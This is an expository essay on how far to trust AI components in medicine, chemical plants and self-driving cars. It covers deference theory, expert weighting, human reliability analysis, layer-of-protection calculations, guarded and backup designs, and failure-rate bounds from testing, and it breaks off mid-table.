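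Another objection is that people who defer completely to a bad authority may never discover that it is bad. Lange thinks AI makes this worse, because AI systems can shape what people read without people noticing, and because these systems don't show hesitation or doubt in their output. The first reason applies more to news feeds and chatbots than to pedestrian detectors. The second is too general, since many models output a confidence score, and mistakes may well be more common when the score is low. A hospital could still entrench a bad model, for example by using the model's marks as the correct answers when training the next version.

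The last objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own reasons. A radiologist who defers to a colleague can usually work out roughly why the colleague reached a conclusion, but many models return only a result. If she defers to such a model and drops her own reasoning, she has no medical reason for the diagnosis. This does no harm while the model is right, but it makes her less able to notice when it is wrong, and Lange warns that she may lose that skill over time.

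None of these objections refutes the arithmetic of the track-record argument. They give reasons to doubt that users will notice when its assumptions fail.

### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the model's output is one reason among others and does not replace them. In practice the proposal is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user still defers by default. The user withholds or reconsiders deference if at least one of four conditions holds:

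1. The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A radiologist who reads 1,000 scans a month would struggle to apply all four. Software can help with the first by comparing the scanner type and the patient's age with a list of approved conditions, but it won't catch a difference that nobody thought to list.

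The radiologist can hardly apply the second condition on her own. Suppose ten of her 1,000 patients each month have cancer and the model normally misses one of them. If an update doubles its miss rate, she would have to notice one extra miss a month, and she may not learn of it until the patient falls ill. A hospital that pools results from many radiologists has a much better chance of spotting the change.

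The third condition requires her to get a second opinion, which takes time or money, and to know who is comparably reliable. If she wrongly counts herself as comparably reliable, every disagreement with the model gives her a reason not to defer, and she no longer defers by default.

She is best placed to judge the fourth condition. She knows that a model that reads only images did not use the patient's blood tests, but she may have no idea what the model used if it reads the whole medical record. The condition is also too easy to satisfy, because a doctor who has met the patient nearly always has information that the model doesn't have. She needs some way to tell how much that extra information should count.

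In a self-driving car, no user can apply these conditions before the brakes engage. Engineers can build in checks on the operating domain and compare the detector's output with a second sensor's, and the manufacturer can monitor errors across its fleet.

Lange accepts that few current AI systems meet the requirements for this kind of deference, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close.

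### What a flag is worth

We can use probability theory to calculate how much the radiologist's extra knowledge should count. Suppose the model screens 10,000 people for a cancer that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of real cancers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy people (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

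Only 90 of the 585 flagged people, or about 15%, have cancer. If the radiologist treated each flag as a diagnosis, she would misdiagnose about 85% of the flagged people. A clear result is much more informative, since only about one cleared person in 940 has cancer.

The table also shows a weakness in the track-record argument. The model classifies 95% of these people correctly, but a rule that cleared everyone would classify 99% correctly and never find a cancer. Higher accuracy is therefore a good reason to defer only if the different kinds of mistake matter equally.

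Now suppose a flagged patient also has a blood marker that occurs in half of people with this cancer and a tenth of people without it. The marker's likelihood ratio is 5, meaning that it is five times as common in people with the cancer. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is 90% divided by 5%. To combine the evidence, the radiologist starts with the odds of cancer before any test, 1 to 99, and multiplies by each ratio:

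(1/99) × 18 × 5 = 90/99

Odds of 90 to 99 correspond to a probability of 90/189, or about 48%. A weaker finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability only from 15% to 21%. If the hospital does a biopsy whenever the probability exceeds 30%, only the blood marker would lead to one. This calculation is more useful than Lange's fourth condition, which calls for the radiologist to reconsider but doesn't specify how far to revise the judgement.

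The multiplication is valid only if the marker still distinguishes sick from healthy people among those the model has flagged. It may not if the model has already used the blood test. Suppose the model often flags healthy people because they have the marker, so that half of the 495 false alarms have it, as do half of the 90 real cases. Because the marker is equally common in both groups, the probability stays at 15%. A radiologist who multiplied by five anyway would count the same test twice and get a figure three times too high.

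In practice the overlap may be partial, which would put the probability of cancer somewhere between 15% and 48%. The hospital can estimate it by checking what fraction of flagged patients with the marker turned out to have cancer, but the radiologist can't work it out from a single scan.

### Weighting several experts

This calculation requires known error rates. Engineers often have to estimate things they have little data on, such as how long a new type of valve will last, and the experts they ask may disagree. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, often called the classical model, that weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers.

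Each expert answers a set of these "seed" questions by giving three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into these ranges, which for 20 questions means 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. For *N* questions, the analyst compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* by computing

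2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The informativeness score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff.

Here are three invented experts, each with 20 seed questions and an assumed informativeness score:

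| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Share of weight (cutoff 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 65% |
| Bolder | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0004 | 0% |

The overconfident expert gives the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fall outside them. Experts' calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while their informativeness usually differs much less, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

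An AI component that predicts a quantity, such as the remaining life of a bearing, could be tested on the same seed questions as the engineers. It could answer thousands of questions, but the comparison is fair only if everyone answers the same number, because a longer test detects smaller flaws in calibration. The answers might also have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score. A good score supports trust only if the seed questions resemble the real ones. The basic method also doesn't correct for shared mistakes, so two models trained on the same data could both receive high weights and then make the same error.

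### Experts who doubt themselves

An expert can be unsure of her own expertise as well as of the facts. A consultant might put the chance of a tumour at 70% and add that a colleague may be a better judge. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest and ask what it takes to defer to them.

The most popular principle, Reflection, is to adopt whatever opinions the expert has. This fails for modest experts, who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose a patient assumes that Dr Shah is the best judge in the hospital, but Dr Shah is only 80% sure of it. To adopt all her opinions, the patient would have to be only 80% sure too, and so give up the assumption.

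A common repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this allows deference to someone who is reliably wrong. In their example, the expert gives only a 20% chance to whichever of two possibilities is true. A person who thinks the two are equally likely can satisfy the repaired principle, yet would lose every even-money bet the expert placed for them.

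Dorst and colleagues propose that a person defers to an expert when they would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own for any decision they might face. For a finite number of possibilities, they prove that this is equivalent to each of two other conditions:

- If the person learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some value, the person's own estimate becomes at least that value too. They call this Total Trust.
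- The person expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

A modest expert can meet these conditions. Suppose an expert gives the first of two possibilities a 90% chance when the first is true, and the second an 80% chance when the second is true. The expert is never certain, but someone who started at 50% for each would do better by using the expert's probabilities. The rule that clears every patient is right 99% of the time but fails the conditions, because it would never send anyone for a biopsy, even when a 1% chance of cancer is enough to justify one.

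A hospital that uses a model to read images wouldn't want it to make every decision. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the same theory, limits the condition to one subject. In its example, a listener thinks there is a 40% chance of rain. The forecaster, Alice, sometimes puts the chance at 75%, and the listener knows that 70% would be more accurate on those days. For any bet on rain, the listener should still prefer Alice's probabilities to their own original 40%. Correcting her 75% to 70% is better still, so deferring to an expert doesn't always mean copying the expert's forecast.

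A hospital could run much the same test on a model that gives each scan a probability of cancer. At least 30% of the scans that score 30% or higher should show cancer, and at most 30% of those that score 30% or lower should. The same must hold for every other threshold. A model fails if only 90% of the scans it scores at 99% or higher show cancer, and it would mislead a surgeon who operates only when the chance is above 95%. If future scans resemble past ones, the hospital may be able to use its records to correct the scores, as the listener corrected Alice's forecast.

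### How people react to errors

A single mistake can justify a large loss of trust in an unfamiliar expert. Suppose a student thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be a good one, who makes errors in 2% of cases, or a poor one, who makes them in 20%. The student should expect an error rate of 11%, rising to 18% after one error but falling only to 10% after one correct answer. If a component has already made 200 errors in 10,000 recorded demands, one more should barely change the estimate.

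Two experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to seeing an expert make a mistake. In one of them, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 online participants played students planning their courses with an adviser. The adviser either made no error or at first failed to notice an invalid course. Some advisers worked without AI, some asked an AI assistant to check the plan, and some had an assistant that monitored them automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

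In a follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 participants imagined being a patient and watched a video of a technician doing an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The technician made either two errors or none, with the same three arrangements. In both experiments, the expert without AI found any errors by checking a book. Every scan ended successfully. Participants in both experiments rated how likely they were to use the expert again, from 1 to 7:

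| Arrangement | Adviser, no error | Adviser, error | Technician, no errors | Technician, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Expert asks AI | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

Errors reduced trust in the human expert even though somebody always corrected them. Across both experiments, the average trust rating fell from 79 to 68 out of 100. Trust in advisers seemed to fall less with AI monitoring, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

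In the ultrasound experiment, automatic monitoring made the technician look more skilled. Technicians who made two errors under automatic monitoring got an average expertise rating of 5.3 out of 7, while those who made none and worked without AI got 4.8. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and Kim and colleagues do not report a test result for this comparison. They found a reliable overall advantage for automatic monitoring in the medical setting, but not in academic advising. A few participants commented that automatic checks looked like a safeguard, while asking the AI for help looked like uncertainty. If such impressions drive the ratings, the ratings are a poor guide to how well the technician scans.

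Participants gave the AI assistant no detectable credit for catching errors. This is surprising, because catching an error is better evidence of skill than approving correct work. An assistant that approved everything would also have been right whenever the expert made no mistakes. However, participants could not independently check whether the assistant was right.

The AI was never wrong in either experiment, so neither shows how people react to AI errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and a 2025 study by Han and Ko, in which trust dropped sharply after obvious errors and partly recovered after corrections. People can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. Abandoning an algorithm after an error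 reduces accuracy if the person who takes over makes more errors of the kinds that matter.

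## An AI component in the operator's place in the safety calculation

A radiologist can reconsider how far to defer to a model each time the two disagree, but the designer of a chemical plant has to estimate years in advance how likely the operator is to respond correctly to an alarm, and then build the other safeguards around that estimate. Engineers have made such estimates since at least the 1970s, and their methods let an analyst replace the operator in the calculation with an AI component and see how the result changes.

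### An error probability for a person

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a defined task. One of its methods, HEART, sorts tasks into nine types. SPAR-H, from the US nuclear industry, uses only two, diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to simply deciding to act, and has a nominal error probability of 0.01. Action covers steps such as pressing a button and has a nominal error probability of 0.001. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, because people rarely act without any thought. An operator who has to work out what an alarm means and then close a valve therefore starts with an error probability of about 0.011, or one in 90.

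The analyst then multiplies this figure, much as in HEART, using eight factors such as available time, stress and training. In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, poor training made an inexperienced operator ten times as likely to fail, which would raise one in 90 to about one in nine. Too little time made failure certain. The time factor depends on how the time available compares with the time the task needs, so 20 minutes may be more than enough to close a valve but far too little to trace a leak.

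These multipliers are less reliable than they look. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces many of them to a 1983 handbook of error rates in nuclear control rooms, which SPAR-H's developers matched to their own factors by judgement. The developers had little data on operators unfit for duty, so they chose a cautious multiplier of 25. It is also uncertain whether the factors multiply. Multiplying them gives a badly trained novice who is also unfit for duty a diagnosis error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 25 = 2.5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

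### Multiplying the safeguards

Layer-of-protection analysis puts the operator in the same calculation as the hardware. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its triggering event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard, or layer:

accident frequency = frequency of triggering event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the triggering event.

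Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may be able to claim 0.01, but nothing lower. The typical figure is about nine times SPAR-H's starting point. One probable reason is that the response depends on a working alarm and a valve that closes, as well as on the operator's thinking. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm with a human response can reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 under fairly light rules. A plant that claims more has to meet the standards for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when a sensor detects danger.

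Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act, has explicit instructions, does not depend on other people, and gets feedback on whether the action is working. They also want the plant to keep drill data or other evidence that its workers can respond in time.

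If an operator's mistake started the event, the analyst can't give any credit for the same operator correcting it, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue or faulty instructions, may still be present. In an example from Bridges and colleagues, an operator fails to switch away from a storage sphere that is running low, one of a row of spheres. The ordinary low-level alarm gets no credit because it is part of the same level indication the operator was already using. A second alarm, driven by the plant's separate safety system, could count because it leaves more than an hour to respond, but only if the plant first wrote instructions and had each operator practise the response once a year.

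### Replacing the operator

Imagine a plant where a tank can overfill and burst. An event that starts an overfill happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. A separate level sensor then sets off an alarm, and the operator fails to close the inlet in one case out of ten. If that happens, a relief valve should open, but it fails once in 100 demands. The accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

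or one accident in 10,000 years.

Now the owner replaces the operator with an AI component that reads the plant's sensors and closes the inlet. It fails in only 2% of cases, so the calculation gives one accident in 50,000 years.

But suppose the overfill starts because a level sensor sticks at "half full", and the AI component reads that same sensor. The control system keeps pumping, and the component doesn't stop it, so the component gets no credit in the calculation. Only the relief valve remains, and the accident frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year. That is ten times the frequency with the operator, even though the component is five times as reliable as the operator.

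In a real plant, the shared sensor would probably cause only some of the triggering events. If it causes 30% of them, the component fails in all of those and in 2% of the rest, or 31.4% of all triggering events.

| Safeguard before the relief valve | Effective probability of failure | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with a separate alarm | 0.1 | 10,000 years |
| AI component with a separate sensor | 0.02 | 50,000 years |
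| AI component sharing the sensor behind 30% of triggers | 0.314 | about 3,200 years |
| AI component sharing the sensor behind all triggers | 1 | 1,000 years |

The operator is safer than the AI component once the shared sensor causes more than about 8% of the triggering events. A better model would hardly help, while a second sensor would help far more. In the 30% case, even a component that was perfect whenever its sensor worked would allow one accident in about 3,300 years.

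The rule about operators who cause the event also applies to AI components. An AI component that runs the pump and causes the overfill should get no credit for stopping it. A second copy of the same model shouldn't get credit either, because it has the same faults as the first, whereas two operators on different shifts may be tired at different times.

A plant probably could not claim 0.02 in its safety calculation either. HSE's rules for alarm responses require a person to respond, so they don't cover a component that acts by itself. The component might count as part of the ordinary control system. According to HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016), the international standard IEC 61511 allows that system a risk reduction factor of less than 10, so the component would get no more credit than the operator. To claim a factor of 50, the owner would probably have to treat the component as a safety instrumented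 system and meet software development standards that a learned component can hardly satisfy. The owner would also need statistical evidence for the 2%.

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, includes both people and machines in a safety calculation for a vessel that separates gas from liquid. Wen assumes that some deviation is always present and multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers: the control system (0.01), operator intervention (0.1), the automatic safety system (0.01) and manual shutdown (0.01). This gives an accident probability of 0.1 in a million. Wen then models the causes of failure and their connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and gets about 8 to 110 in a million. Part of the gap comes from different input figures, but the multiplication also counts human action twice. If one operator does both jobs, a single lapse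 can disable two layers, and the rules of Bridges and colleagues would not allow both to be counted. Without the manual shutdown, the multiplication gives 10 in a million, which falls within the network's range. Wen's "AI" is mostly conventional automation, so the figures are weak evidence about learned components.

Engineers can also put an AI component in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system and sets a maximum failure probability for its learned sign detector. For simplicity, it assumes that the camera works, the data arrive intact and nothing in the scene resembles the sign. A real analysis would have to include these problems, and lookalikes are an obvious source of error for a sign detector.

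### Which adjustments carry over

A plant's designer would also want to know how the AI component's 2% changes when conditions get worse. For an operator, the designer can estimate this at least roughly from the factors used in human reliability analysis. Most of these factors have a counterpart in an AI component, though often a loose one.

| Factor | What matters for an operator | Nearest counterpart in an AI component |
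|---|---|---|
| Available time | Time to spare beyond what the task needs | Whether the output arrives before the deadline |
| Stress | Threat, noise, overload | None, although stressful situations are often unusual ones |
| Complexity | Ambiguity, number of things to track | Ambiguous inputs, but not necessarily those that people find hard |
| Experience and training | Practice, including on rare events | How well the training data cover rare events |
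| Procedures | Clear written steps | None for a detector; the written instructions for a language model |
| Ergonomics | Readable displays, well-placed controls | Quality and position of the sensors |
| Fitness for duty | Illness, fatigue, alcohol | Dirty lenses, failing hardware |
| Crew dynamics | Communication within the team | Handover between the component and people |

Stress is the most misleading of these. Whaley and colleagues reserve high stress ratings for situations outside what operators have experienced or trained for. Such situations probably lie outside an AI component's training data as well, so an analyst who deletes the stress multiplier because the component doesn't panic should keep a penalty for them under another name.

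Training is also hard to rate for an AI component. SPAR-H generally treats less than six months of relevant experience or training as low, but a model that doesn't learn in service is no better after six months of use. If a model does learn in service, any analysis of its behaviour soon goes out of date, as *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) points out.

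The multipliers are harder to adapt to AI components than the names of the factors. Analysts can use a multiplier of ten for poor training in many different plants because people are fairly alike, but AI components are not. Darkness might double one detector's error rate and multiply another's by 50, and retraining could reverse which detector it affects more. Engineers therefore have to measure the effects for each version of each component. They can run these tests on a large scale, whereas no plant can put its operators through 10,000 emergencies.

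Skogstad and colleagues focus mainly on AI that assists people. They think analysts could account for it through existing factors, such as software quality or even teamwork, but nobody chose the values of those factors with AI in mind. They would prefer new types of task and new factors. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), may suit AI components somewhat better. It splits a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and an AI component often takes over only one or two of these.

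If the plant's owner keeps the operator as a backup to the AI component, the operator has to act only when the component fails, which is once in 500 years instead of once in ten. An analyst who still used 0.1 for the operator's probability of failure would calculate one accident in 500,000 years. If the operator, out of practice, failed half the time, the figure would be one in 100,000 years. Skogstad and colleagues warn that it is easy to be too optimistic about people who almost never have to act. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a guide from the consultancy Human Reliability, proposes adding factors for how often the system needs a person to step in and how hard it is to take over.

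### From trusting the component to guarding it

An analyst can also start from an acceptable accident rate and calculate how often the AI component may fail. If the plant's owner accepts one accident in 10,000 years, the component may fail in up to 10% of cases. If the owner adds another independent shutdown mechanism that fails once in 100 demands, the plant meets the target even if the component fails every time.

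Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs. At one end, engineers try to make the AI component itself dependable through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions, and claim credit for this in the safety case. At the other end, they claim no credit for the component and surround it with simpler mechanisms that they can assure by conventional means. Engineers took a similar approach years ago when they had to use off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

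The designs separate perception from action. The perception part describes the surroundings, which might mean listing nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and the action part chooses what to do.

In an unguarded design, the chosen action goes straight to the controls. Any serious mistake in either part can cause an accident.

An assured backup is a conventional mechanism with its own sensors that can override the AI. For example, a drone may fly under AI control inside an approved block of airspace while an ordinary navigation system tracks its position and turns it back at the boundary. The backup works the same way regardless of why the drone strayed. Engineers can confine many robots this way.

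A guard can instead check the AI's chosen action against the AI's own description of its surroundings. In a self-driving car, the guard might use the speed and braking distance to calculate whether a planned turn would hit any pedestrian in that description. Engineers can verify this calculation thoroughly, but it can't account for a pedestrian the AI left out.

Diverse perception gives the guard a second description of the car's surroundings, from other sensors or differently built software, which may include a pedestrian the main system missed. The second system can also be simpler, because the guard may only need to detect that something is there and keep the car well away from it, while the main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go.

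Some made-up numbers show how much the designs differ. Suppose a car's perception component misses one obstacle in 10,000, and its action component makes a dangerous choice for one in 10,000 of the obstacles reported to it. The guard blocks every dangerous action involving an obstacle in its description. A second perception system misses a tenth of the obstacles that the main one misses. The assured backup can handle 90% of dangerous situations, whatever their cause, and works in 999 out of 1,000 of those.

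| Design | Failures per obstacle | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 1 in 5,000 | Unassured |
| Guard sharing the AI's perception | 1 in 10,000 | Can't be assured |
| Guard with diverse perception | 1 in 100,000 | Weakly assured at best |
| Assured backup | about 1 in 50,000 | Can be assured if it covers enough hazards |
| Diverse perception and assured backup | about 1 in a million | Assured by the backup, which has less to do |

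The guard that shares the AI's perception only halves the failure rate, because it stops all the bad decisions but does nothing about missed obstacles. Diverse perception achieves a lower failure rate than the backup, yet Bloomfield and Rushby put more confidence in the backup, because the figure for diverse perception depends on how often both perception systems are assumed to miss the same obstacle. The failure rate would be about one in 50 million if the two systems failed independently, but one in 10,000, as with shared perception, if they always missed the same obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that such failures are independent. Some scenes are hard to interpret, such as one in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a robotaxi. They doubt that any test set would have included that scene.

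Engineers can reduce failures more by extending the backup to more dangerous situations than by making it more reliable. Extending it from 90% to 99% of dangerous situations would cut failures about ninefold, while making it work every time in the situations it already covers would barely change the result.

### Why perception is the weak point

Engineers can write down the physics needed to check an action such as braking. But checking the statement that the road is clear requires another observation of the road, and any system able to interpret that observation will probably depend on machine learning too.

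A bad description of a car's surroundings contributed to a fatal crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car struck a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, classifications from the lidar, a laser scanner, switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". The tracking software never worked out her path. A guard that relied on this description would have had no path to compare with its braking distances, even if it had calculated those distances perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's way of combining its sensors particularly poor. Engineers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure them.

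Much research on perception aims to make systems robust to small changes in an image. Techniques for guaranteeing this robustness work only for relatively simple systems, not for a car's object detector. Robustness alone is also not enough, because a detector can give the same wrong answer for every version of an image.

Bloomfield and Rushby see more promise in perception that works by prediction, as human perception probably does. The system uses its current description to predict the next sensor data, then corrects the description where the prediction was wrong. If a vehicle that the car has been following suddenly disappears from the data, an ordinary detector might just drop it from the list. A predictive system would register a large error, and a slower reasoning process could suggest that something undetected, such as a white truck against pale clouds, is blocking the view. The car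 could then move over as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach would justify only modest confidence, so they would still want an assured backup.

Sometimes the designer can avoid the problem altogether. A shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares a road with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own fenced track.

### Outputs that can be checked

A train timetable is hard to write but easy to check. A short conventional program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same track at the same time, whether an AI system, a skilled planner or a random process wrote the timetable. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about plans, schedules and software code. If a checking tool rejects the AI system's work, the system can use the tool's error report to try again.

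Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried this on the structural analysis of a section of wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. An AI system wrote the program that generates the spar's three-dimensional shape. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before it could be used in the analysis, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The stress values looked good, but there wasn't enough evidence that the simulation's grid was fine enough to make them reliable, so the result went to an engineer instead of counting as a pass. This is a single case that Tan set up and ran, and it shows the value of deciding in advance what happens when evidence falls short, but not that the wing is safe.

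Tan also distinguishes two ways a check can mislead. The checking program may be faulty, or it may correctly test a rule that leaves out part of what people need. For example, a program could confirm every dimension of a bracket without revealing that no mechanic can reach the bolts. Checks can also fail on unusual designs. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an aeroplane with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to analyse.

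Perception rarely produces outputs of this kind, and when it does, often only one of the possible answers is practical to check. If the image-reading model marks a tumour, the hospital can do a biopsy, but it can't biopsy everyone whose scan the model clears to find the few tumours it missed. Missed detections are usually the errors that matter for safety.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, presented at the ESREL 2025 conference on safety and reliability, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that engineers spend too much effort on making AI safe and too little on using it safely. They observe that people seldom want AI for the sake of safety, and usually want it because it drives more smoothly or runs a process more efficiently. The AI itself doesn't have to be safe if something else keeps the system safe.

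Suppose a plant already has a conventional control system and an independent safety system. Winther and Fredriksen would add an AI controller and a monitor that watches the state of the plant. If the AI lets the plant drift too far, the monitor hands control back to the conventional system. The engineers have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety system, but they don't have to prove anything about the AI's decisions. The AI could even keep learning while it runs the plant.

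If the plant has no independent safety system, the old control system has to serve as the backup, and the engineers have more to prove. They must show that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old system can recover from whatever state it is given, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so. Whether this works depends largely on how quickly the plant can become unsafe. A large tank that takes an hour to fill leaves plenty of time to switch, while a car at motorway speed may leave almost none.

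An AI controller's failures can lead to accidents even in a plant with an independent safety system, because every shutdown is a demand on a system that sometimes fails. Winther and Fredriksen are only partly right to conclude that, with such a system, the AI's failures are mainly a reliability problem because they cause shutdowns, not accidents. If an AI controller in the imaginary plant started an overfill once a year instead of once a decade, while the operator and the relief valve stayed as they were, accidents would rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. HSE makes the same point about ordinary control systems, whose failures can raise the demand on the safety system. The monitor is therefore more important to safety than Winther and Fredriksen's argument suggests.

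Winther and Fredriksen's car example is also less convincing than their plant examples. They suggest using AI for cruise control and blind-spot warnings, but keeping the car in its lane with simple sensors and a cable buried in the road, which would mean rebuilding the roads. For avoiding collisions, they propose radar or lidar with simple rules. Bloomfield and Rushby are more cautious about such simple safeguards. They cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, many of which a forward-looking brake can't prevent. They also cite tests in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks in autonomous driving. Their advice to look for a conventional safeguard first is still sensible, but it helps most where the danger can be easily measured,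 for example as a level, a pressure or a position.

### What guards cost

A guard has to leave the system alone nearly all the time. Suppose a car's emergency brake checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It would brake needlessly about every 28 hours of driving. If a real emergency came up once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 36 false alarms for each one, and any of them could cause a rear-end collision. A less sensitive guard would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Human operators can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, which is partly why Bridges and colleagues value them.

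Guards also tend to be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose AI correctly classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. To avoid triggering the backup, the AI must sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre. A guard that checks each output can also reject a good decision that doesn't fit its simpler rules, which limits how sophisticated the AI's decisions can be. Winther and Fredriksen see this as a reason to monitor the state of the system instead, which gives the AI more freedom but leaves less time to intervene.

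Nuclear power stations use several layers of control to avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. An ordinary control system runs the plant, and a limitation system corrects it when it strays from normal operation. The shutdown system acts only if both fail. In a car, a safety system with its own AI perception could serve as the limitation system. It would detect an unidentified obstruction early and change lanes, so the emergency brake would rarely have to act. Such a system could be useful without strong assurance, because the emergency brake would remain as the backup.

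Another option is to have several assured backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while on a motorway, a backup using cameras and conventional image processing could look further ahead and reduce speed gently. Engineers then also have to assure the mechanism that recognises which conditions apply and selects the right backup.

All these guards need a safe state to fall back on. A chemical plant can usually close a valve and a train can stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Even for a car, stopping isn't always safe. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a car that halts in front of a fire engine can endanger people without hitting anyone.

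## What a record of past performance proves about the failure rate

The owner of the imaginary plant assumed that the AI component fails to stop 2% of overfills. To support that figure, the owner could run the component through simulated overfills and count the failures. If it closes the inlet in all 150 trials, the owner can claim with 95% confidence that it fails at most 2% of the time. By the same reasoning, no practical test can support a claim of one failure in a billion.

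### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a component has the same probability *p* of failing on every demand, and the demands are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. Its chance of handling *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

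*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A pedestrian detector needs about 30,000 demands without a miss to support a claim of at most one miss in 10,000 with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that passes 4,602 tests, which supports a failure probability below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

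*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the component has a 95% probability of being good enough. If a company tests 100 detectors whose failure rates are all exactly at the bound, about five will pass by luck.

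A record with a few failures still supports a claim about the failure rate, but a weaker one. The bounds below come from the same kind of calculation, which finds the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Demands needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
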